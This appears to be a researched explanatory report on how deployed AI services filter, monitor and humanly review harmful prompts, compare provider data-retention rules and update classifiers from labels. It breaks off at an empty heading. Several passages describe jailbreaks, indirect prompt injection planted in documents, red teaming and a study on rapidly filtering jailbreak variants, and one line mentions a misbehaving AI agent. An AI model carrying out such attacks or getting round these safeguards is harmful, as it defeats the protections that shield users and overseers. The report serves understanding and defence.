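# Human feedback and harmful prompts in deployed generative AI services: how it works and how it is evaluated

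## What happens when someone sends a harmful prompt to an AI service?

A generative AI service uses a model, which is a program trained on large amounts of data, to produce text, images or computer code in response to a user's request, called a prompt. Most prompts are ordinary requests for help with things like homework, emails or software. In a small share, the user asks for dangerous help, tries to get around the service's rules, or reveals that somebody is in danger. Companies respond by using models trained to refuse, filtering automatically, monitoring accounts over time, and having people read some of what the automatic systems flag. Human feedback here means any human judgment that goes back to the service, from a paid reviewer's assessment to a user's click on a thumbs-down button.

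### Who can see a prompt, and who can act on it

Suppose a chain of hardware shops puts a shopping assistant on its website. OpenAI, the model developer, trained the model behind the assistant. Microsoft, the cloud provider, hosts the model and sells access to it. The chain is the customer, because it builds a product on the model, and the shopper who types the prompts is the end user. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, OpenAI both trains the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT and runs the service, with no customer in between.

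OpenAI can't read what the shopper types. Microsoft states that prompts and answers on the models it hosts this way are not available to the companies that developed them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page from the guide to the European edition of Amazon's cloud, describes a similar rule for the text that AWS retains. A developer whose model runs on another company's cloud therefore influences what happens mostly in advance, by training the model and attaching conditions to it. Anthropic, for example, attaches data policies to some of its Claude models that apply on every cloud offering them.

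Microsoft's abuse monitoring analyzes traffic for signs that an account breaks the rules. It works on each customer's instance of the service, so a thousand shoppers using the same instance look like one source. In 2024, Microsoft described a separate feature that scores individual end users, but it depends on the customer sending an identifier with each request. OpenAI offers customers a similar optional field.

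The hardware chain is usually the only party that can shut out one particular shopper, but it may not have the evidence it needs. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, logging is off until the customer turns it on, according to AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*. A customer that never turned it on may learn of a problem from Amazon and have no record of its own.

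### Three kinds of harmful input

**Requests for dangerous help** are the most obvious kind of harmful prompt. The service should withhold whatever would help someone do harm, and as little else as possible. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training models to refuse instructions, tactics and planning that could enable violence, while still discussing violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons. A model that refuses to discuss violence at all fails many people who have good reasons to ask. Declining or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal.

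**Attempts to defeat the safeguards** may contain nothing violent or obscene. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained or configured to refuse, and a filter that looks for hateful or violent language can easily miss one. Microsoft therefore gives "user prompt attacks" their own category and classifier (a program that sorts material into categories, as an email spam filter does). Blocking one attempt achieves little if the sender can try again, so the service also needs to keep track of earlier attempts. Microsoft's abuse monitoring treats recurring jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent, which raises an account's score. An attack may also come from someone other than the user. In what Microsoft calls an indirect attack, a third party plants instructions in a document that the model later reads, and the person who opened the document has done nothing wrong.

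**Messages that reveal danger** need a different response. Someone who writes that they want to die may not have asked for anything forbidden, and a bare refusal gives them no help. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes work with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on how models should respond to such messages without simply refusing to engage. ChatGPT shows local helplines and is trained to refuse to describe methods of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an option for adult users to name someone in advance for OpenAI to alert. A trained reviewer checks each case before OpenAI sends an alert, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. The alert gives the general reason for concern but leaves out the conversation. OpenAI notifies the police if it judges a danger to other people to be imminent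 and credible.

The wrong response to a prompt can do damage. Microsoft sorts self-harm content into four levels (safe, low, medium and high). Its example of low-level content is a person who is struggling with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's death and asks for advice. The strictest filter setting blocks low-level content as well as medium and high. If a customer chose this setting out of caution, the service would answer that person with an error code, which might be all they received unless the customer had written a kinder message.

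Often nobody can tell from one message which kind it is. A question about the lethal dose of a common drug could come from a nurse, a poisoner or someone in despair. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, OpenAI built test conversations in which the intent is typically clear only from the whole exchange. This is a large part of why checking continues after the answer is sent.

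### One prompt, from filter to consequence

In an invented example, a shopper on the hardware chain's website types: "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I put in its food so that it dies and the vet can't tell?"

An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model. Microsoft's filter uses the same four levels for violence, and its description of the medium level includes requests for instructions on a violent act against an animal, so it could plausibly rate this prompt medium. The chain decided beforehand which levels to block. If it blocks medium and above, its software receives an error and the shopper sees whatever message the chain wrote for such cases. If it blocks only high-level content, the prompt goes through to the model.

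All this happens while the shopper waits, so it has to take on the order of milliseconds. A sample reply from Moderation API, a company that sells such checks, shows a processing time of 245 milliseconds, though this is an illustration rather than a measurement. If Microsoft's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request goes ahead unfiltered, and the reply includes an error note that the chain's software has to check for.

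Next, the model may refuse, as it was trained to do. The refusal is an answer written by the model itself, not a decision made by a separate program, and it takes about as long as any other answer, usually seconds. A good refusal would decline to name a poison and might suggest ways to deal with the noise. Training makes such an answer likely but doesn't guarantee it.

An output filter then checks the model's answer, also within moments. If the service delivers answers whole, the filter can block a bad one before the user sees any of it. Many services instead stream the text to the screen as the model produces it, so the filter may cut in after the user has read the opening lines. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way around this for some high-risk biology and cybersecurity requests. A fast classifier monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the stream while a slower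 check decides whether the content is harmful. The user sees a delay, then either the rest of the answer or a notice that the content can't be shown. OpenAI tells users that the notice alone doesn't mean they have broken the rules. Services can add more checks when the model works as an agent, which means it can use tools such as a web browser or a company database. Microsoft offers two, still in preview: one on what the agent sends to a tool and one on what the tool sends back.

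So far only seconds have passed, and no person at any of the companies has read anything. The slower part of the process takes hours or days, and most prompts never enter it. Abuse monitoring looks for patterns, such as how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is and whether it seems deliberate. One question about a dog would probably not be flagged, but a series of similar questions mixed with jailbreak attempts might be, meaning that an automatic system marks them as possibly breaking the rules. At Microsoft, another AI model usually examines flagged material first, and an employee may read it if the automatic review's confidence is too low.

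In human review, a person reads flagged material and decides what it is and what to do about it. At OpenAI, reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation, or pass it on for closer investigation.

The hardware chain, rather than the shopper, may face the consequences. Microsoft emails its customer, the chain, and usually gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending its access. AWS asks customers to acknowledge an abuse report within 24 hours, say how many days their investigation will need, and then report what they found and changed. The chain decides whether to warn or ban the shopper, if it can identify him. If he had typed the same thing into ChatGPT, OpenAI could have closed his account directly, and he could have appealed. If he had written there about poisoning the neighbour, with signs that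 he meant to do it soon, OpenAI's reviewers could have referred him to the police.

### Where human judgment comes in

People's judgments enter this path in three roles, and they do different work.

Some people label examples for training. They mark a prompt as harmful or harmless, or pick the better of two answers, and developers use these labels to build filters and models. The expertise can come from outside the company. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons from a list of warning signs supplied by the NNSA, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff had spent a year red teaming Claude (trying, with permission, to make it fail). Developers also need labels to test a filter, because they can only measure how often it is right if someone has decided which examples are harmful.

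Other people review flagged cases. Their decision settles what happens to one account or conversation, but it isn't necessarily used to improve the filter. Google's *Additional usage policies*, the rules for software that connects to its Gemini models, allow employees to confirm or correct a flag, but Google says it does not train models on the data it logs for abuse monitoring. The filter may well repeat a mistake that a reviewer has corrected. Google does use the votes of people who choose between two answers in its AI Studio tool to develop its products.

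The remaining judgments come from outside, as user ratings, complaints, reports of abuse, and appeals. They matter because reviewers mostly see what the automatic systems have flagged, so an outsider may be the only person able to notice a harmful answer that gets past every check. But outside feedback can be slow to help the person who gives it. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down on a blocked answer helps to improve its systems but does not immediately lift extra checks on the user's account.

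### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

A filter can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is harmless material that it treats as harmful. A false negative is harmful material that it lets through. Two measures summarise how it is doing:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the filter flags.

Many classifiers give each item a score, or a level such as Microsoft's, and someone has to set the threshold at which the system acts. The table below shows one imaginary filter at three thresholds, checking 10,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful.

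| Filter flags | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed (false negatives) | Harmless, flagged (false positives) | Harmless, passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and above | 95 | 5 | 475 | 9,425 | 17% | 95% |
| Medium and above | 80 | 20 | 120 | 9,780 | 40% | 80% |
| High only | 50 | 50 | 10 | 9,890 | 83% | 50% |

All three rows show the same filter at different thresholds. In the middle row, the filter flags 200 prompts, and 80 of them are harmful, so precision is 80/200, or 40%. It catches 80 of the 100 harmful prompts, so recall is 80%. Lowering the threshold to the top row catches 15 more harmful prompts but also flags 355 more harmless ones. Raising it to the bottom row flags very few harmless prompts but misses half of the harmful ones.

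Most of the middle row's flags are wrong, even though the filter flags only about 1.2% of harmless prompts, because there are 99 harmless prompts for every harmful one. Even a small share of the harmless prompts outnumbers the harmful prompts the filter catches. Harmful prompts can be rarer still in real traffic. If the same 100 harmful prompts were among a million, a filter with the same error rates would raise about 12,200 flags, of which 80, or roughly one in 150, would be right. As an indication of how rare some problems are, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with its GPT-5.6 Sol model would break its harassment policy, though that figure counts the model's outputs, not users' prompts.

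The best threshold depends on what happens to flagged text. If the service blocks the answer, a false positive denies a user the help they asked for. If it only sends the text to a second, more careful check, a false positive just uses some computing time, so the threshold can safely be lower. OpenAI uses this second approach for biology and cybersecurity. A fast classifier picks out conversations on those topics, and a slower model judges their content. On test sets that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, the combined system had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not publish precision with these recall figures, so it is unclear from them how many harmless conversations the system would stop.

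The same trade-off appears in trained refusals, where nobody sets a numerical threshold. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided over-refusal on 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its share of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. A better model or filter can reduce both errors at once, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. OpenAI reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones.

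## When does a person at the cloud provider read a prompt?

Nobody at the cloud provider reads most prompts. Microsoft and Google allow employees to read a customer's prompts only after an automatic system has flagged something, and both exempt some customers from this review. As late as April 2026, Amazon told Bedrock customers that nobody would read their prompts. It now makes exceptions, chiefly for a few of the most capable Claude models. Whether anyone could see the question about the neighbour's dog therefore depends a good deal on which model the hardware chain picked and what kind of contract it signed.

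### Microsoft: an AI model reads first

Microsoft's procedure covers the models, including OpenAI's, that it sells under its own terms on Foundry, its platform for hosted models. After its systems flag a customer's traffic, Microsoft may select a sample of the prompts and answers for review, so some flagged material is probably never reviewed.

An AI model normally reviews the sample first, and an employee may step in if the model's confidence is too low. The monitoring system doesn't store text for the automated review. Microsoft also allows human review when the automated review is unavailable, so employees could read more text during an outage. The employee follows set guidelines and either confirms or corrects the classification. Microsoft contacts the customer only after confirmed abuse passes a threshold.

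Microsoft restricts these employees' access to the text. They use secure access workstations (computers locked down for sensitive work), and a team manager has to approve access when the need arises. They look up individual requests by ID number. Microsoft keeps the text in the region where the customer set up the service, even if the customer chose a "Global" deployment, in which computers in other regions may process the prompt. For services in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers work there too.

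It is less clear how long Microsoft keeps the text. eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024) quoted the company's documentation at the time, under which Microsoft stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. An answer on the company's help forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), repeated that limit. Microsoft's documentation from May 2026 gives no number of days and describes what looks like a narrower practice, in which the company stores text for human review but not for automated review. The change may be due to AI review, which Microsoft added to its documentation in November 2024, because a company that can check text automatically has less reason to keep all of it for people to read.

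Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may have no right to let Microsoft's staff read what their users type. Microsoft offers them "modified abuse monitoring", which switches off both the storage and the human review. Customers have to apply, and Microsoft considers only customers and partners that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme. The criteria may be stricter for some advanced models. An approved customer can check that the change has taken effect in its account, where an entry called "ContentLogging" should read "false".

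Automated review may continue under this arrangement. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask them to turn human review back on. Microsoft also warns that detection may be less accurate when no person is involved. It doesn't say how much less accurate, or whether the system would miss more abuse or wrongly flag more customers. Both could happen, because the cases that would have gone to a person are largely the ones the AI model was unsure about. Without a person, the system has to either let them go, which lets some abuse through, or act on them, which penalises some innocent customers. Microsoft tells customers with modified monitoring to be ready to answer a notice, to avoid an interruption to their service if possible.

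None of this applies to Claude on Foundry, where Microsoft provides the platform but Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reported that automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's trust and safety staff. Some customer data can therefore leave Azure, Microsoft's cloud, even under the "Hosted on Azure" option. InfoQ also quoted someone who works with Dutch financial companies and whose client, a big bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data.

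### Google: three sets of rules

Google Cloud, which sells hosted models, has separate rules for ordinary models, for what it calls Google Frontier Models, and for other developers' "Advanced AI".

With ordinary models, Google Cloud logs prompts for abuse monitoring only if its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigating. It may then keep the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones. In 2025 Google set the limit at 30 days. Microsoft uses an AI reviewer between the classifier and the employee, but Google doesn't describe one. If something looks wrong, Google may ask the customer to explain, and it can suspend or close the account if the abuse is severe or continues.

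This logging applies only to customers on Google's standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract that larger organisations typically sign, are exempt by default. In August 2026 Google still let customers apply for an exemption through a form, but its November rules no longer mention one. The exemption depends on the contract, regardless of how risky the prompts are. If the hardware chain had signed up online and used an ordinary Gemini model, a Google employee could read a flagged question about poisoning a dog. Google would by default not log the same question for this purpose if a multinational with a master agreement ran the assistant.

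The Google Frontier Models category so far holds one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), whose name suggests that it refuses fewer cybersecurity requests than usual. Google may log this model's prompts and answers even if no classifier has flagged them, and may keep them for up to 30 days. Automated systems then look for patterns of use, partly by turning the text into "anonymized shingles". In computing, shingles are short overlapping runs of words that make near-identical texts easy to spot.

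Google may have a person read flagged prompts from customers on the online terms, but not from those with a master agreement. It says the logs of master-agreement customers meet its standards for zero data retention because they stay inside the customer's own environment and nobody at Google reads them. Zero data retention normally means that the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers after processing them, so Google is stretching the term to cover text that may exist for a month.

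Google's strictest rules cover Advanced AI: all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. They also cover some recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models when a customer uses them under Anthropic's programme for verified cybersecurity work. Under these rules, Google logs every prompt and answer and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Automated tools search the logs, and authorised employees may assess what the tools flag.

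To get access, a customer must normally accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, a contract amendment. By accepting, the customer instructs Google to store the customer's text outside the customer's account and to review it with automated tools or, where necessary, with people. The addendum overrides any earlier choice by the customer, and having a master agreement does not automatically exempt the customer. An earlier version, from May 2026, allowed Google Cloud 60 days.

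Exemptions from these rules depend on the model developer, even though Google keeps the logs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains the process for OpenAI's flagship models. The customer asks Google, which forwards the request to OpenAI for a decision. Once OpenAI approves a project, Google stops writing that project's prompts and answers to disk and no longer asks for the addendum. An exemption the customer already has for buying directly from OpenAI doesn't apply to use through Google.

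For customers without approval, Google's general rules for Advanced AI provide for storage in the region the customer selected, but the page on OpenAI's models lists the United States as the location of the logs. A European company would be wise to ask Google which rule applies before sending anything sensitive.

### Amazon Bedrock: from no human review to some

In April 2026 AWS described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated. Classifiers looked for harmful content and repeated behaviour, and no person could see customers' prompts or the models' outputs. Bedrock didn't store that text or share it with model developers, though AWS might send them anonymised statistics from the classifiers.

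This changed on 9 June 2026, when AWS began to offer Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required 30-day data retention and human review for the model on every platform. To use it on Bedrock, customers had to turn on a setting that let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. AWS warned that the data would then leave its "data and security boundary". According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Bedrock had passed many companies' legal and security checks because of the old guarantee. Access ended on 12 June, when AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw the model from all users, citing a US export-control directive.

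Fable 5 later returned under different terms. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a page in the main Bedrock guide, customers using Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must choose a setting called "aws_review". AWS then keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them, but it doesn't share them with Anthropic. The June setting still exists, but AWS now calls it legacy and no longer shares anything when a customer switches it on.

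The main guide and the one for AWS's separate European cloud differ on how much a person may read. In the European guide, AWS limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. In the main guide, AWS says it may review the retained data "on any request" and doesn't mention a flag. The European description may just be more precise, but a cautious customer on the main service would assume the broader rule.

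Most other models on Bedrock don't require human review. With Claude Opus 4.8, for example, AWS keeps nothing, whichever setting the customer chooses. With most OpenAI models, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis and doesn't mention any human reader. If a customer has forbidden retention and calls a model that requires it, Bedrock rejects the request. A company can also forbid retention centrally, so that a single developer can't opt in unnoticed.

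One exception doesn't depend on the model. If Bedrock detects an image that appears to show child sexual abuse, AWS may store and review the image, but only to decide whether it does show abuse. AWS may also report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that collects such reports. In April, AWS had mentioned only automatic blocking and reporting.

### Does Anthropic see the prompts?

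AWS says its staff don't read prompts on Bedrock. On Google Cloud, people apparently do, at least for some models. To use Claude Fable 5 there, a customer has to turn on the sharing of prompts and answers with Anthropic, which Google Cloud lists as a step in enabling the model. Google Cloud then sends the logged text to Anthropic in real time so that Anthropic's trust and safety team can look for abuse. Google's November 2026 rules still include this requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Administrators can block the sharing, but then they can't meet the condition for using these models.

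Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* suggests otherwise, telling customers that retained data "stays in GCP", meaning Google's cloud. Perhaps the stored copy stays with Google while Anthropic's systems analyse a live feed, but neither company says so.

Google's account of whether Anthropic can see the text is more convincing because it names the exact setting that customers must switch on, and it fits Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* better. Under these terms, Anthropic normally has no access to what customers type on Bedrock or Google's platform. The exception is "Covered Models", Anthropic's label for its most capable models, currently the Fable and Mythos lines. Anthropic may retain and review data from those models even if it earlier promised zero retention. The exception doesn't name a particular cloud, so AWS's current practice, rather than Anthropic's contract,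 seems to keep Bedrock prompts away from Anthropic. AWS words this cautiously, writing that it doesn't share content with developers "today".

Where Anthropic holds the data, its employees can't read it by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automatic flag, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* gave a two-year limit for flagged data when the model came out.

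### The rules side by side

The table covers the cloud providers' own rules, so it leaves out Claude on Foundry, where Anthropic is in charge of the data.

| Service | What can lead to human review | Who reviews | What the provider stores, and for how long | Who is exempt | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: models it sells itself | A flag or an abusive pattern, if the AI reviewer is unsure or unavailable | Authorised Microsoft employees | Text for human review; no current number of days (up to 30 in early 2025) | Customers with modified abuse monitoring | Email, chance to respond in most cases, suspension or termination |
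| Google: ordinary models | Classifiers detect suspicious activity | Authorised Google employees | Prompts, up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement | Request to explain, suspension or termination |
| Google: Google Frontier Models | Classifiers flag a prompt | Google | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days, in the customer's environment | Customers with a master agreement (from human review only) | No separate action listed |
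| Google: other developers' Advanced AI | Automated tools flag a prompt | Authorised Google employees; Anthropic also receives text from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Projects with the developer's approval, for some models | Request to explain, suspension or termination |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | A classifier flag (European guide) or any request (main guide) | AWS | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Customers eligible for an Anthropic programme, described below | Email asking about use, possible suspension |
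| Bedrock: most OpenAI models | None described, apart from suspected child abuse images | Automated systems | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Eligible customers, on request | Email asking about use, possible suspension |
| Bedrock: most other models | Suspected child abuse images only | AWS | Nothing, apart from such images | No exemption from the image rule | Blocking, a report to the authorities, possible suspension |

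### Confidentiality against detection

Developers want logs because some misuse is invisible in a single message. A filter that checks each prompt without keeping a record can't detect that fifty unremarkable requests from several accounts belong to one operation. Anthropic gives espionage by governments and data extortion as examples. In its September 2026 announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company again argued for logs, reporting substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. In some cases, criminals had stolen a business customer's login details, so monitoring can also protect the customer.

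This is a good argument for keeping text long enough to compare it, and Microsoft's pattern scoring relies on much the same idea. The argument is weaker for letting an outsider read the text, because software can do the comparing. Anthropic's reason for human review is that a person can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. The announcement doesn't give a figure for how much misuse was found through the 30-day logs that instant checks would have missed. Without that figure, it's hard to judge how much safety customers gain by giving up privacy.

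A promise of careful handling doesn't fully answer the objections of customers with sensitive data. Lawyers hold privileged material, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports about patients. Strict rules often govern who may see such data, so an outside reviewer may have no right to read it, even with the best intentions.

InfoQ collected several reactions to the June launch on Bedrock. One user, who had health data and the contract with AWS that US law requires for handling it, asked whether Anthropic would sign one too. A German user called the new condition a deal-breaker and expected many European companies to feel the same. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher who writes for Securosis, argued that AWS had given up Bedrock's main attraction, its position as a neutral party between customers and model developers. He also pointed out that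 US legal demands can reach data held by Anthropic, a US company. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft also balked at the policy.

AWS later decided to do the reviewing itself, which addresses Farris's complaint about neutrality. The change helps less for a law firm that can't let any outsider read its files, whether at Anthropic or Amazon.

The September announcement offered a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic and send any warnings straight to the customer. The customer's staff decide what to do, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

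This keeps the detection but changes who reads the prompts. It should work well when the culprit is a thief with a stolen password, an employee or a misbehaving AI agent, because the customer then wants to stop the abuse as much as Anthropic does. It looks weaker if the customer is the abuser, since the warning goes to the people it is about. Anthropic keeps some protection in that case, because it chooses which customers are eligible and its real-time classifiers and usage rules still apply.

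The transition is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own argument that stored logs are necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a phased introduction of the safeguards from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention, which on Bedrock lasts until 31 December 2026. For those customers, Anthropic temporarily does without the logs. Presumably it considers them unlikely to misuse the models, and it may withdraw the arrangement if they do.

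Microsoft and Google also tend to give their exemptions to customers they already know through an account team or a signed contract. This is a reasonable way to limit risk, but it makes smaller customers more likely to have their prompts read, even if they have done nothing wrong. The hardware chain would probably not qualify for Anthropic's temporary arrangement even if it grew very large, because the arrangement is for a customer's internal business applications and the chain's shopping assistant is open to the public.

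## How does human feedback change the filters and the model?

Suppose a Microsoft employee reads the shopper's question about the neighbour's dog and decides that the filter rated it too low. That decision settles the case but doesn't change the filter for the next shopper who asks the same thing. To improve the filter, somebody must turn the decision into a new training example, a clearer rule or a different threshold. Human feedback can also change the model itself, which matters when a prompt gets past the filter.

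### Where the feedback comes from

Companies pay contractors to rate answers in bulk and bring in experts when rating them takes special knowledge. Before releasing Copilot Health, an assistant for medical questions, Microsoft had more than 250 licensed clinicians and some members of the public judge its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety (Microsoft, *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 2026). Users also rate answers by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

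Other feedback comes from people who report problems. Microsoft has an online portal for reporting abuse of the OpenAI models it hosts, and an email address for reporting problematic content. Security researchers also look for flaws, and companies with bug bounties pay outsiders who find and report them.

In 2025, the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates such reports, received over 11,000 submissions and escalated more than 600 of them to full AI safety or security cases. The most common subjects were malicious use; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and command injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run their own commands.

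These figures show how much the channel is used, but they don't reliably measure how often AI goes wrong. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 11,000 submissions concerned AI, so "one in 18" can't be read as the share of AI reports that had merit. Escalation doesn't prove a fault either. Microsoft classified 28% of cases as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as "not a safety harm", and it couldn't reproduce 4.5%. "AI-derived harm" accounted for 13%, or about 80 cases if the breakdown covers the 600. The count also leaves out problems that nobody noticed or reported.

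Microsoft says it used lessons from these cases to adjust its safeguards, especially in Copilot products that handle content from users. It doesn't say how many cases led to a change, how long the changes took, or how much the safeguards improved.

### How a filter learns from labels

A filter learns from examples that people have labelled, so its makers first need to find useful examples to label. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the filter behind its moderation service. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts contained self-harm, so someone labelling prompts at random would have to read about 2,500 on average to find one.

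OpenAI used active learning, in which the current filter is used to help choose what people label next. The team took a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with the filter. They chose some items for labelling at random, so that the training data still resembled ordinary traffic. They chose others because their scores were high, which meant they were probably harmful, or close to 0.5, where the filter's predictions were least certain.

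To measure how much this helped, the team ran the same training procedure twice, starting each time from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the filter scored 500,000 pieces of real traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. The team picked those 2,000 at random in one run and by active learning in the other. About 40% of the actively chosen items were undesirable in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For self-harm the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 37 examples instead of two. Active learning also produced a better filter in every category.

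The method can miss harmful prompts that the filter confidently scores as harmless. Two of its three ways of choosing examples rely on the filter's own scores, so these prompts can reach a labeller only through the random part of the sample, where they are extremely rare. Outside reports and red teaming help to find them.

Labels can be wrong. OpenAI held regular sessions to discuss borderline cases and rewrote its instructions when outside labellers and its own auditors disagreed. It also found that measuring how often labellers and auditors agreed was a nearly useless check. If about 97% of random samples are harmless, a labeller who marks everything as harmless will agree with a careful auditor about 97% of the time. Markov and colleagues instead audited, for each category, ten items that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the filter rated as probably harmful. Auditing the first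 group reveals harmless items that labellers marked as harmful, and auditing the second helps find harmful items that they missed.

Another check used the filter to look for bad labels. The team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it wasn't trained on. If the model disagreed with an item's human label, the team treated the item as suspect. If an audit of some suspect items found that more than 30% had the wrong label, people relabelled all the suspect items.

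A filter can learn the wrong pattern even from correct labels. Of 21 training examples that contained the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, and the filter learned to treat the phrase as hateful. An earlier version also classified the words "black women" as hate speech with high confidence. In response, OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples, many of which paired the same insult with a group of people in one sentence and with an object, such as a blanket, in another. On real traffic, the filter's score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551. The score summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds, and a perfect filter would get 1.

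After retraining a filter, the developer still has to set its threshold, and sometimes an update changes only the threshold. While testing its image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft found that the model could add children to a picture when the user hadn't asked for any, for example when given a prompt about people on a trampoline. The team changed the sensitivity threshold, knowing that the system would then block some harmless images. Microsoft judged this acceptable because the risk concerned children.

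### Updating a filter after a single report

Active learning takes repeated rounds of labelling, which is slow if a new jailbreak is already spreading. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a filter could learn from a single observed example of each type of attack. They had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on each example, so that they did not need to observe many more attacks. They then retrained a filter on the variations and harmless prompts.

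The experiment covered six types of attack on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. After one example of each type, the best method cut the attacks' success rate by an average of 99.6%. The cut was 93.6% for altered versions of the attacks that were kept out of the training data. After retraining with the full set of artificial variations, the average success rate across both kinds of test was about 1.3%, compared with 12% without them.

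A filter can stop more attacks simply by blocking more prompts, so the researchers set the new threshold to keep the overall refusal rate the same. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. However, those prompts came from a public collection whose makers had already removed inappropriate content, and the filter had been trained on prompts from the same collection. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the filter treats harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse asking about a lethal dose.

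Peng and colleagues also assumed that someone would notice the successful attack. An automatic judge did this in the tests, but a real service depends on monitoring, researchers and users, so they recommended bug bounties. They also warned that rapid updates may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can do great damage, because the update comes after the answer. In those cases, a developer has reason to start with a filter that blocks too much and relax it later.

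### Relaxing a filter: the Fable 5 biology update

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all questions about biology because its tests suggested that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic sent blocked questions to Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, so users still got an answer. It expected many false positives, but argued that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

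Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) described the revision. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the filter's "constitution", the written rules on what to block and allow, and spelled out the harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve either good or harmful research).

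In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model after the update. Users should find it much easier to get help from Fable 5 with lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less.

The 85% reduction covers all diverted questions, not only false positives. If the old filter diverted 100 questions, 10 of them correctly, an 85% reduction means the new filter diverts 15. If those 15 include all 10, false positives have fallen from 90 to 5. If they include only 6 of the 10, false positives have fallen to 9, but the filter now misses 4 questions it used to catch. Anthropic didn't publish the filter's recall before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, was lost.

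Unlike in OpenAI's 2022 work, experts influenced the filter mainly by commenting on general rules, and Anthropic generated examples from those rules. This is much faster than collecting thousands of individual judgments, but a badly drafted rule can repeat the same mistake throughout the training set. Someone still needs to check the results against real questions, and Anthropic asked users to keep sending feedback.

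### How ratings change the model's own answers

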